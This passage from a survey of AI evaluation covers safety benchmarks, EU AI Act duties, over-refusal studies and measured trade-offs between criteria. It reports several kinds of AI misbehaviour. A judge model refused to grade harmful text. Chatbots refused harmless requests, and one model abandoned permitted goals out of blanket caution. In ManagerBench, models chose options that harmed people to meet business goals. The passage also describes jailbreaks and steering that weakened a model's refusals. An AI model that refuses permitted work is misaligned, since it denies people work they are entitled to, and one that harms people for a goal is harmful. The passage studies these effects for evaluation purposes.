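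The separate safety benchmark, *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), came out in November 2024 and has five tests covering six risks: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. BBQ, the stereotype test that HELM had used in 2022 as an extra check on bias, became the main test of discrimination and part of a safety score. In the other four tests, two language models judge each reply and can consider the request as well as the reply's wording.

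Using models as judges creates a new difficulty because some refuse to grade harmful text. When Kaiyom and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to grade another model's replies to harmful requests, it produced usable grades for only 72.8% of the replies. They chose GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B instead, which graded almost all of them.

One good reason to test safety separately is that nearly every model's toxicity was close to zero in HELM's core scenarios, since questions about science or films seldom provoke abuse. Toxic prompts produced much more toxicity. Special tests are therefore better for finding rare harms, while measuring every criterion in the same scenarios is better for qualities such as calibration, which vary between ordinary uses. By splitting the criteria up, the group gained more detailed safety tests but gave up its original aim of measuring them all in the same setting.

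HELM Capabilities, a leaderboard for general abilities, later joined HELM Safety as one of the project's two flagships, according to the copy of HELM's documentation on Ecosyste.ms. More specialised leaderboards followed. Stanford CRFM (2025) describes HELM Long Context, which tests models on very long documents and takes a simple average of five accuracy-type scores. As with the Dynascore, equal weights do not give the scores equal influence. Differences in summarising novels change the average by at most 0.013, while differences on questions that require combining several passages change it by up to 0.07. HELM Arabic, from the same year, averages a safety test with six others, mostly of knowledge and language, so high scores on those tests can offset unsafe replies.

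HELM's original idea has lasted best in benchmarks for single fields. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, MedHELM applies HELM's principles of broad coverage, several metrics and standard conditions to medical tasks chosen with clinicians. It is easier to decide which metrics matter within one field because the users have similar needs.

Keeping any of these tables useful takes continual work. Models improve until a test no longer separates them. This has happened with one of HELM Safety's five tests, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* page lists as saturated after results from 81 models. According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, the project stopped adding features and leaderboard results on 1 June 2026, and volunteers now maintain the software. Anyone can still test a new model with the efficiency, bias and toxicity metrics on Stanford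 CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* page, but they will have to pay for the runs and publish the results themselves.

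## Lists of criteria in rules: the NIST framework and the EU AI Act

HELM kept the seven criteria that outsiders could measure. Governments and standards bodies instead based their lists on the qualities people should be able to expect of AI, and mostly left measurement for later. Many companies now use these lists in their policies, and the European Union has written much of one list into law.

### Five lists compared

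- An expert group advising the European Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019, with seven requirements. In 2020 it added ALTAI, a list of questions that developers can use to assess their own systems.
- The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted five principles for AI in 2019 and revised them in 2024.
- NIST, the US standards institute, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. This voluntary guide names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI.
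- ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, extended their general model of software quality to AI in 2023, in a standard called ISO/IEC 25059. They were working on a new version in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg.
- Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, divides responsible AI into 14 dimensions.

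In the table, "heading" means that the criterion, or a close equivalent, appears in the title of a list item. "Part" means that the criterion falls under an item with a different title.

| Criterion | EU experts | OECD | NIST | ISO/IEC 25059 | AI Index | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy or validity | Part | Part | Heading | Heading | Heading | All |
| Robustness | Heading | Heading | Part | Part | Heading | All |
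| Safety | Heading | Heading | Heading | Part | Heading | All |
| Security | Part | Heading | Heading | Heading | Heading | All |
| Transparency or explainability | Heading | Heading | Heading | Part | Heading | All |
| Fairness | Heading | Heading | Heading | Part | Heading | All |
| Privacy | Heading | Heading | Heading | Part | Heading | All |
| Accountability | Heading | Heading | Heading | Part | Heading | All |
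| Human oversight | Heading | Part | No | Part | Heading | Four |
| Sustainability | Heading | Heading | No | Part | Heading | Four |
| Speed and computing cost | No | No | No | Heading | No | One |

Eight criteria appear in all five lists. NIST discusses human oversight elsewhere in its framework but does not list it among the seven characteristics. None of the lists has a heading for calibration, although measuring it produced some of the clearest new information in HELM. The AI Index comes closest to covering calibration, since its "factuality and truthfulness" dimension includes being honest about uncertainty.

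The five groups' agreement on the same eight criteria is partly a result of copying, so they did not reach it independently. Stanford HAI cites the EU, OECD and NIST texts as references for its dimensions. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) found that the main frameworks it examined either drew on the EU's seven requirements or overlapped heavily with them.

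### One word, several meanings

Some of the shared words also mean different things:

- Robustness in the AI Index includes resistance to attack. NIST puts attacks under "secure and resilient", and the EU AI Act puts them under cybersecurity. The same successful attack could therefore count against a system's robustness in one report and its security in another.
- Accountability in the AI Index means that somebody is clearly responsible, and legally liable, for what a system does. In the ISO model it is a part of security, and means that people can trace an action to whoever carried it out.
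- Reliability in NIST's framework means working as required, without failure, for a given time. The AI Index combines it with validity and defines the pair largely by acceptable performance, which is close to accuracy.
- Fairness in the AI Index means preventing "unjustified discrimination". ProPublica and Northpointe could both have accepted that definition, because they disagreed about which differences were unjustified.

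The EU and NIST lists both describe "trustworthy" AI. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and differs from user trust, which is a person's willingness to rely on it. A hospital could check a sepsis model against all seven NIST characteristics without learning whether its nurses believe the alerts. The ISO model partly covers user trust, because it includes users' confidence in a system as part of their satisfaction with it. The other lists don't cover it, and researchers study it through experiments with people.

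### What the AI Act asks of high-risk systems

The AI Act turns several of these criteria into legal duties. Its most detailed testing rules are for high-risk systems, such as those used in education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. McCormack and Bendechache summarise the rules, and Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, quote the main articles:

- Accuracy: a system must reach an "appropriate level". Its instructions must state that level and the metrics behind it. The developer's technical documentation must also give the accuracy for particular groups of people and explain why the metrics suit the system.
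- Robustness: a system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example by having backup components. If it keeps learning after release, the developer must limit the risk that biased outputs will distort what it learns next.
- Cybersecurity: a system must withstand outsiders' attempts to change its behaviour, including adversarial examples and tampering with its training data.
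- Bias in data: developers must look for biases that could endanger people, violate their rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The training and test data must be relevant, representative enough for the purpose and as free of errors as possible.
- Human oversight: the people in charge of a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The design must also help them notice when they are relying on it too much.

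The Act sets no pass marks for these duties. The developer of a sepsis model that identifies 60% of cases would have to publish that figure, but the Act has no threshold for judging whether 60% is appropriate. The developer of a risk score like COMPAS would have to report results by group, but could still choose which error rates to equalise. Guldimann and colleagues note that legislators deliberately use broad terms to leave judges some discretion.

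### Which duties apply in December 2026

None of the duties listed above applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. EU lawmakers postponed both dates in an amendment of 8 July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), citing delays to technical standards as one reason. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

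The current dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, and enforcement of the rules already in place |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material, and the end of a grace period for marking AI-generated content |
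| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses that the Act lists itself |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover |

Developers of general-purpose models, which include the language models behind chatbots, must already document the results of their evaluations, with an exception for some openly released models. If a model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risk", its developer must also test it with deliberate attacks and keep a record of the tests. These duties have applied since August 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since August 2026.

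The amendment also removed an obstacle to fairness testing. To compare error rates between ethnic groups, a developer must know who belongs to which group, but EU data protection law restricts the use of such information. The original Act let developers of high-risk systems use it in exceptional cases to find and correct bias. The amendment extended that permission, with the same safeguards, to developers of other AI systems and to organisations that use AI.

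### The technical standards

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail that the Act leaves out. The European Commission requested them in ten areas, including accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, data quality and human oversight. Developers can choose whether to follow them. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, once the Commission has approved a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system complying with it meets the corresponding legal requirements, so the burden of proof falls on the authorities.

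The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline, April 2025, and then an extended one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. They responded by asking for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, as described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Several members of the technical committee warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus, the law firm CMS reported.

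By late October 2026 one of the standards, EN 18286, had legal effect. It came out in July and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it is about quality management systems, the procedures a company uses to organise and check its work. The standard therefore covers how companies should manage testing, but does not specify how accurate a particular system should be.

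The standards that deal more directly with measurement are still drafts. The comment period on a draft about accuracy and robustness ended in January 2026, according to *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), a listing by Serbia's standards institute, ISS. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as the planned publication date for the cybersecurity standard. Portail Qualité's sheet also lists standards on bias and dataset quality as in development.

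International standards are further along. By July 2026, ISO and IEC's joint AI committee had published 44 and had 48 in development. Developers can't simply use these instead. The best-known, ISO/IEC 42001, helps an organisation set up a management system for AI, but the Commission considers its goals and definitions too different from the Act's.

A complainant questioned the transparency of the two bodies that make the standards and the range of experts on their AI committee, and on 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the standard-setting process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

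### From principle to number: COMPL-AI

Researchers did not have to wait for the standards to try turning the Act into tests. Guldimann and colleagues, from ETH Zurich, the company LatticeFlow AI and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, built a set of benchmarks called COMPL-AI for language models. They describe it as an unofficial interpretation with no legal force. For robustness, it works like this:

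1. One of the Act's ethical principles calls for "robustness in case of problems".
2. Article 15 makes this more specific, asking for resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies.
3. The researchers translated the article into a technical requirement, "robustness and predictability".
4. They chose tests for it. Some repeat the MMLU exam questions with misspellings, dialect or new wording. Others make a small change to a text that should change the model's answer, or check whether a model's answers contradict each other.
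5. They put every result on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged the results for each requirement and then averaged the requirements under each principle.

The fourth step involves the most judgement. These tests cover small changes in wording, and a separate set covers attacks. None covers a shift in population, which a hospital buying a sepsis model would worry about most.

The table gives results for four of the 12 models that Guldimann and colleagues tested. Some figures for commercial models rely on published scores or leave out tests that the researchers could not run.

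| | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical robustness and safety | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Privacy and data governance | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Transparency | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Overall | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

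Small models generally did badly on robustness and safety, and almost all the models did badly on fairness. The researchers think this is probably because developers had concentrated on capabilities.

The overall score is the average of the five rows. The researchers weighted them equally because the Act doesn't rank its requirements. But as with Dynaboard, equal weights did not give the criteria equal influence, and the overall ranking mostly reflects robustness and safety. Across all 12 models, differences in robustness and safety change the overall score by up to 0.09, differences in fairness by 0.02 and differences in privacy by only 0.002.

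A score of 0.84 also doesn't tell a developer whether a model is legal, since neither the Act nor COMPL-AI sets a minimum. And for several requirements the researchers had no usable test:

- Corrigibility, or how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome, had no clear technical definition and no benchmark.
- Explainability had no adequate tools, either for explaining a language model's output or for measuring how good an explanation is. Models can describe their reasons when asked, but those descriptions are often unreliable.
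- Human oversight depends on the whole system and the people around it, so the researchers derived no test for the model alone.
- The suitability of training data was impossible to check from outside because the researchers had no access to the data.

Privacy did have a test, which checked whether a model would reveal personal details, such as an email address, that it had memorised in training. Every model got a perfect score, meaning that the test detected no memorised details, but the researchers did not conclude that the models were safe with personal data. They lacked most of the training data and had to search for details from a public dataset that the models might never have seen. Someone who read only the table would probably think the models did best on privacy.

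The Act requires that people who use a system be able to interpret its output. As a substitute for interpretability, COMPL-AI measures calibration error, as HELM does. This helps a user judge how far to believe an answer, but does not show how the model arrived at it. A model could therefore get credit for the same behaviour under "interpretability" in COMPL-AI and "calibration" in HELM.

McCormack and Bendechache found a similar gap in the wider literature. They started from 971 papers and drew on 63 publications for their findings on how to measure the EU's seven requirements. Only fairness had a well-developed set of metrics. For the other six requirements, they could offer only starting points and a few individual metrics. Even fairness is less settled than this suggests, because its metrics include the incompatible ones from the COMPAS dispute.

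### Guidance or box-ticking

Supporters of official lists can point out that the lists give everyone the same questions. A hospital comparing three suppliers can ask each for evidence on robustness and bias, and a supplier with none is at a disadvantage. The European Commission similarly argues that with standards, companies know what to do and authorities know "what they need to check".

Companies say the lists affect them. In the survey in the AI Index, 36% of organisations named ISO/IEC 42001 as an influence on their responsible AI practices in 2025, and 33% named the NIST framework. Both were new entries that year, so the figures do not show a trend. The most common answer was the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, at 60%, down from 65% in 2024. The share of organisations reporting no regulatory influence fell from 17% to 12%.

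These answers show that organisations know the documents and feel some pressure from them, but not that they test their systems any differently. An organisation can satisfy ISO/IEC 42001 by having the right procedures, whatever its models score. McCormack and Bendechache report a related criticism of the original proposal for the AI Act, that it left businesses to assess themselves and gave them no criteria for doing so. A company could then choose an easy robustness test, record the result and count the criterion as met. The lists also don't settle what to do when criteria conflict, and Stanford HAI says that no framework exists for handling such trade-offs.

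The critics are right that a criterion without a threshold proves little, but no single threshold would suit every system. A false-alarm rate that is tolerable in a sepsis model might be unacceptable in a tool that helps decide who goes to jail. A better rule would make developers set their own thresholds before testing and publish their reasons. The AI Index gives an example of this under validity and reliability: a team sets its target accuracy and failure limits before launch, tests the system against them and keeps monitoring it afterwards. Buyers can write the same conditions into contracts now, without waiting until December 2027.

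## Safety and its trade-offs: AILuminate and aiXamine

All five official lists include safety, but none states how safe a chatbot has to be. MLCommons, a consortium of AI companies and universities, offers one answer in AILuminate, a benchmark that gives each chatbot one of five safety grades. Its first full version came out on 4 December 2024, according to AIwire. In AILuminate, safety means avoiding harmful replies. Some other tests also count refusing a harmless request as a safety failure.

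### How AILuminate sets a grade

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists 12 hazards in three groups:

- Physical hazards are violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- Non-physical hazards are non-violent crimes, hate, defamation, breaches of privacy and breaches of intellectual property.
- Contextual hazards are sexual content and unqualified advice on medicine, law, finance or elections.

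A written standard defines what counts as a violation for each hazard. For example, medical advice without a disclaimer is a violation, so a chatbot could lose marks for a correct answer.

MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes more than 24,000 prompts per language. Developers can practise on 12,000 public ones, and the official test uses another 12,000 that MLCommons keeps private so that nobody can train a model on them. The prompts imitate people with at most moderate expertise who either intend harm or are vulnerable. A group of AI models judges whether each reply breaks the standard. The benchmark covers English and French, and MLCommons is developing Chinese and Hindi versions.

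Most of the grades depend on a comparison with a reference system. MLCommons builds the reference from the two best-performing open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Suppose that this reference gives 120 violating replies to the 12,000 private prompts, a rate of 1%. The grades would then be:

| Grade | Rule | Violating replies in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of replies, whatever the reference does | Fewer than 12 |
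| Very good | Less than half as many as the reference | 12 to 59 |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times as many | 60 to 180 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many | 181 to 360 |
| Poor | More than three times as many | More than 360 |

A chatbot with 240 violating replies has a violation rate of 2%, twice the reference rate, so its grade is "fair". If better small models later halved the reference rate to 0.5%, the same chatbot would have four times the reference rate and drop to "poor" without any change in its behaviour. Only "excellent" has a fixed standard. MLCommons warns that a good grade means low risk compared with current models, not an absence of risk. A chatbot that matched the original 1% reference rate would still give 10,000 violating replies per million requests of this kind.

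Errors by the judging models can also change a grade, because violations are rare. Suppose the judges miss 10% of violations and wrongly flag 1% of acceptable replies. The reference, with 120 real violations, would get about 227 flags, of which 119 would be wrong. A chatbot with 48 real violations would get about 163 flags. It should earn "very good" because it has 40% as many violations as the reference, but it would earn only "good" because it has 72% as many flags. MLCommons says the results are substantially uncertain because of judging errors, the choice of prompts and variation in a chatbot's replies to the same prompt.

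The test also leaves out long conversations, since each prompt stands alone. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the developers of an earlier version listed faults that could give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers worked to fix them for AILuminate, and many more faults emerged over the following months.

### The published results

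MLCommons' list has grades for 15 systems, all from 2024:

| Grade | Systems |
|---|---|
| Excellent | None |
| Very good | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 9B, Phi 3.5 MoE |
| Good | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi 3.5 Mini, and Mistral Large and Ministral 8B with moderation |
| Fair | Mistral Large and Ministral 8B without moderation |
| Poor | OLMo 7B |

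These grades are little help in choosing between the models of December 2026, but they show that size is a poor guide to safety. Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, got a better grade than Llama 3.1, with 405 billion. Adding software that moderated the output raised both Mistral models from "fair" to "good", so a grade describes a whole system and may not hold for the same model in another product. Stanford HAI also lists Microsoft's Phi 4 as "very good". It gives Mistral Large the same grade, higher than either of that model's grades on MLCommons' list.

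HELM Safety, which averages five tests, has newer results but no longer separates the best models well. According to Stanford HAI, most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98, and models from 2023 generally score lower. A gap of 0.02 between two leading models could reflect the choice of tests as easily as a real difference in safety.

A high safety score in ordinary use also doesn't guarantee that a system will withstand deliberate misuse. In a draft AILuminate benchmark, nearly every system scored lower when testers tried to get round its safeguards, in some cases by a full grade or more.

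### Over-refusal

A chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score on any test that counted only harmful replies. Testers therefore also need to measure the share of harmless requests that the chatbot answers. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. For instance, a chatbot might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because of the word "kill".

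Consider four invented chatbots:

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% |
| Answers everything | 0% | 100% |
| Strict | 98% | 67% |
| Lenient | 94% | 94% |

The strict chatbot looks better if a tester reports only the first column. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful. The strict chatbot then gives 0.4 fewer harmful replies per 1,000 requests than the lenient one but refuses about 267 more harmless requests. It is the better choice only if one harmful reply is more than about 670 times as bad as one needless refusal. That may well be true if the harmful reply is help with a weapon, but it is unlikely if the reply is a rude joke.

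HELM Safety includes XSTest, a test with harmless requests of this kind, but averages its result with those of four other tests. A reader who sees only the average cannot tell whether a model lost points by giving harmful replies or by refusing harmless requests.

Models that make decisions can also be too cautious. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) gave models the role of a manager in 2,440 scenarios. In 1,428, one option met the business goal but harmed people, and the other was safe but less effective. In the remaining 1,012, meeting the goal harmed only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, so it was the sensible choice. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the results on the two sets of scenarios, which is closer to the lower result than an ordinary average would be.

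| | Avoided harm to people | Met the goal when only objects were at risk | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.9% | 12.9% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 87.5% | 44.1% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 44.1% | 97.3% | 60.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 84.6% | 67.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4 had the best result on harm to people, but it also usually gave up its goal when furniture was at risk. A tester who saw only the results on harm to people would have mistaken this general caution for concern about people.

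The formula for the overall score gives equal weight to harming people and damaging furniture, so GPT-4o ranks above GPT-5 even though GPT-4o chose to harm people in more than half of the scenarios. The formula also does not account for how severe each harm is.

### aiXamine's comparison of 121 models

Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, measured over-refusal together with other criteria in a much larger study. They ran 46 tests on 121 models, with more than 5,000 test runs in all. They grouped the tests into nine "services":

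- Safety and reliability covers hallucination (making things up), the security of computer code that the model writes, safety alignment (handling harmful requests properly) and over-refusal.
- Security and robustness covers altered text, unfamiliar styles of writing and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards.
- Privacy and fairness has one service for each.

Every service has a score from 0 to 100, and higher is always better. A high over-refusal score therefore means that a model refuses few harmless requests. The overall score is the average of all nine. The table gives four of the services for six models:

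| | Overall | Safety alignment | Jailbreak resistance | Over-refusal | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.8 | 95.6 | 90.2 | 87.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 | 80.6 | 93.2 | 70.3 | 94.4 | 65.1 |
| Claude 4.5 | 80.0 | 97.0 | 98.5 | 82.3 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o | 78.0 | 97.5 | 51.4 | 94.4 | 91.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.3 | 85.6 | 99.5 | 79.6 | 48.4 |
| Claude 3.5 | 75.1 | 99.3 | 70.5 | 67.2 | 80.8 |

Claude 3.5 had the highest safety alignment score, but it refused about one in three harmless requests. GPT-4o scored only 1.8 points lower on safety alignment and 27 points higher on over-refusal, where a higher score means fewer harmless requests refused, but it was much easier to jailbreak.

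Deniz and colleagues then calculated correlations between the services. A correlation runs from −1, when one score always falls as the other rises, to 1, when they rise together perfectly:

- Models with better jailbreak resistance tended to refuse more harmless requests, with a correlation of −0.39 between the two scores. For safety alignment and over-refusal it was −0.22.
- Privacy was nearly independent of most other services. The average strength of its correlations, ignoring their direction, was 0.13, and six of the eight were too weak to distinguish from chance. The main exception was safety alignment, at 0.38.
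- Some related services rose together, as accuracy, robustness and fairness had in HELM. The correlation was 0.73 between hallucination and code security, and 0.75 between resistance to altered text and to unfamiliar styles.

Deniz and colleagues' figures support a weaker conclusion than their claim that developers have to accept a "safety tax" in the form of over-refusal. Jailbreak resistance accounts for about 15% of the variation in over-refusal (a correlation of −0.39), and safety alignment accounts for about 5%. Most of the variation has other causes, so a developer can do much better than the average trade-off. GPT-5, for example, does well on both jailbreak resistance and over-refusal, scoring close to 90 on each.

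The privacy result also depends on what the tests measure. COMPL-AI checked only whether models had memorised personal details, and gave every model a perfect privacy score. aiXamine also tests judgement, such as whether a model recognises that a request for someone's bank details is sensitive, so models can fail in more ways.

Averages hide large differences within a service, too. A typical model's best and worst categories were 47 points apart within a single jailbreak test and 41 points apart for over-refusal. A model that resists one kind of misuse may therefore fail against another, and a buyer would need the results by category to find out. The overall ranking also depends on how the services are weighted. When Deniz and colleagues reweighted them for six kinds of user, such as health care providers, GPT-4o moved by as many as 13 places.

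All of these results compare different models. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o had different developers, data and policies, so comparing them cannot show what would happen if Anthropic made one of its models stricter. A 2024 comparison of 11 models by Cecchini and colleagues, which Stanford HAI describes, has the same limitation. In it, GPT-4 led on robustness and accuracy, while the much smaller Llama 2 7B was best at avoiding toxic text. To find out whether improving one criterion worsens another, researchers have to change one model and test it before and after.

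### Reducing one bias can increase another

In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained each of three small open models on 3,847 questions about gender from BBQ, the stereotype test. For each question, they showed the model a right and a wrong answer and adjusted it to prefer the right one. They then tested the models on other questions about gender and on BBQ's other categories.

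Accuracy rose in every category when the researchers combined ambiguous and clear questions. But for physical appearance, the two kinds of question moved in opposite directions:

| Accuracy on physical appearance | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions, before training | 88.8% | 57.6% | 88.1% |
| Ambiguous questions, after training | 77.8% | 43.3% | 85.7% |
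| Clear questions, before training | 47.3% | 68.0% | 66.9% |
| Clear questions, after training | 72.5% | 88.2% | 75.6% |

One possible explanation is that the training made the models more likely to name a person instead of answering "unknown", which raises accuracy when the text gives the answer and lowers it when it doesn't. Llama's accuracy on ambiguous questions also fell by 4.0 percentage points for disability and 5.6 for sexual orientation. Most other categories improved, including race, where its accuracy on ambiguous questions rose by 11.6 points.

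Researchers call such side effects bias spillover. This experiment shows that they can happen, but not what causes them. Paraschou and colleagues did not train a comparison model on unrelated questions, so they cannot separate the effect of the gender content from the effect of extra practice with the format. They also used only one training method. Whatever the cause, a developer who looked only at the combined scores would have reported an improvement in every category.

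### Truthfulness against safety

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, found a much larger side effect in Llama 3 8B. They identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that went with false answers, then suppressed it with increasing strength. The model became more truthful, but it also began to comply with harmful requests from two standard test sets:

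| Strength of the change | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Unsafe replies, AdvBench | Unsafe replies, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

The researchers traced the problem to parts of the model that affect both false answers and refusals, so suppressing false answers also weakened refusals. This overlap comes from how Llama 3 stores information, and another model might not have it.

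They also developed a training method that protects the features linked to refusal. When they used it to train the model on common-sense questions, average accuracy on seven tests rose from 67.2% to 75.1%. A standard lightweight method reached 76.4% but raised the share of unsafe replies on AdvBench from 0.8% to 2.9%, whereas the protective method lowered it to 0.6%. The protective method therefore removed most of the conflict between usefulness and safety in this case. Accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA rose only from 34.8% to 36.5%, so the experiment is weaker evidence about truthfulness and doesn't show whether a large gain there would also leave safety intact.

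### Side effects of other training methods

Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, is an efficient way to pass on reasoning skills. Deniz and colleagues compared two Llama and Qwen models with versions distilled by different methods. Training on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, sharply reduced resistance to altered text, in one case from 56.9 to 2.6. Another method, IDA, reduced it only moderately in Llama and improved it in Qwen.

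The researchers think the DeepSeek method fails because the small model only copies the large one's answers and gets no correction on its own answers. When they checked the models' internal activity, they found that the DeepSeek versions had changed far more than the IDA versions, which fits this explanation. But most of the tests involve choosing between two or three labels, and random guessing should score well above 2.6, so some of the collapse may come from answers that the scoring software could not use.

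Training on harmless data can also make a model less safe. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) trained 235 variants of four open models on ordinary conversations, using four methods that need little computing power. Safety fell most in Google's Gemma and stayed comparatively stable in Llama. Methods that add small trainable parts inside the model generally did less damage than those that add a trained prompt. Variants that became safer did not reliably become fairer, so developers need to test safety and fairness separately.

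Stanford HAI describes two further experiments outside language models. Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024) trained image classifiers on four sets of faces, trying to improve one criterion at a time:

- Differential privacy adds random noise during training to hide any one person's data. It improved privacy on all four sets but reduced fairness, explainability and accuracy, which fell by up to 33 percentage points.
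- Training for fairness worked only on the set with the most uneven mix of people, and it reduced explainability and robustness on all four.
- Training on more varied pictures, to improve robustness, also improved accuracy and explainability. Privacy and fairness fell only slightly.

Wasif and colleagues (2025) studied federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without exchanging patients' records. In a test on Alzheimer's scans, adding more noise to protect privacy lowered accuracy by 14.8 percentage points. Hospitals with little data were affected most, and their missed diagnoses rose by 21.4%. Methods that used encryption instead of noise kept fairness more stable, but needed two to three times as much computing power.

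### Safetywashing

Ren, Basart and colleagues raised the opposite worry in *Safetywashing* (2024), that safety scores often rise with general ability and so add little information. They used common benchmarks to score the general capability of many language models, then compared those scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety results were strongly correlated with capability. A developer could therefore build a more capable model, do nothing extra about safety and still report progress on it, which they called safetywashing.

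The argument is similar to the objection that HELM's robustness scores mostly repeat its accuracy scores. It is most convincing for tests where the safe answer is the correct one. Hallucination and code security are examples, and Deniz and colleagues link their strong correlation to improvements in core capabilities. The rising HELM Safety scores are harder to interpret, because newer models are more capable and have usually had more safety training too.

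Later evidence suggests that other safety scores do not simply follow capability:

- Larger models were safer in aiXamine only up to a point. The overall score of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 rose from 59.0 to 73.4 as its size grew from 0.8 to 4 billion parameters, but by only about three more points at 27 billion.
- Privacy often got worse in newer models. It fell between generations in six of seven model families, although in one of them by only 0.2 points. GPT-5 scored 3.8 points higher overall than GPT-4o and 21.7 points lower on privacy.
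- Reasoning models are not reliably safer. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, found that the best ones were often as vulnerable as other models on safety, robustness and privacy, or more so.
- Models can recognise harm and still choose it. When Simhi and colleagues asked models directly how harmful the options in ManagerBench were, their answers agreed with people's. Models that chose the harmful option did so because they gave priority to the goal.

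The ManagerBench result is the strongest of these because it separates the ability to recognise harm from the tendency to avoid it. The others are indirect, because size and release date are only rough measures of capability. None of these studies repeated the original check against a general capability score. Developers who claim progress on safety could do this by showing that a new model is safer than others of similar ability.

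### Which trade-offs are unavoidable

Some trade-offs follow from mathematics, so no training method can remove them unless an assumption changes. One example is the conflict between definitions of fairness in the COMPAS dispute. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) proved that another exists between helpfulness and harmlessness.

In one model, a defender and an attacker have directly opposed interests, and an AI gives both the same advice because it cannot tell who is asking. If the AI always gives enough advice for the defender to work out her best strategy, an attacker with at least the same computing ability can work it out too, and can then calculate the best attack relatively easily. The AI therefore cannot be fully helpful to defenders in every case and also withhold what attackers need.

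A simple game shows what the AI loses by not knowing who is asking. A defender and an attacker each search one of two places for a treasure. If only one of them finds it, that player gets all of it. Otherwise, they share it equally. Without advice, each gets half on average. If the AI tells only the defender where to look, she gets all of the treasure when the attacker guesses wrong and half when he guesses right, an average of three-quarters. If it tells both players, each gets half.

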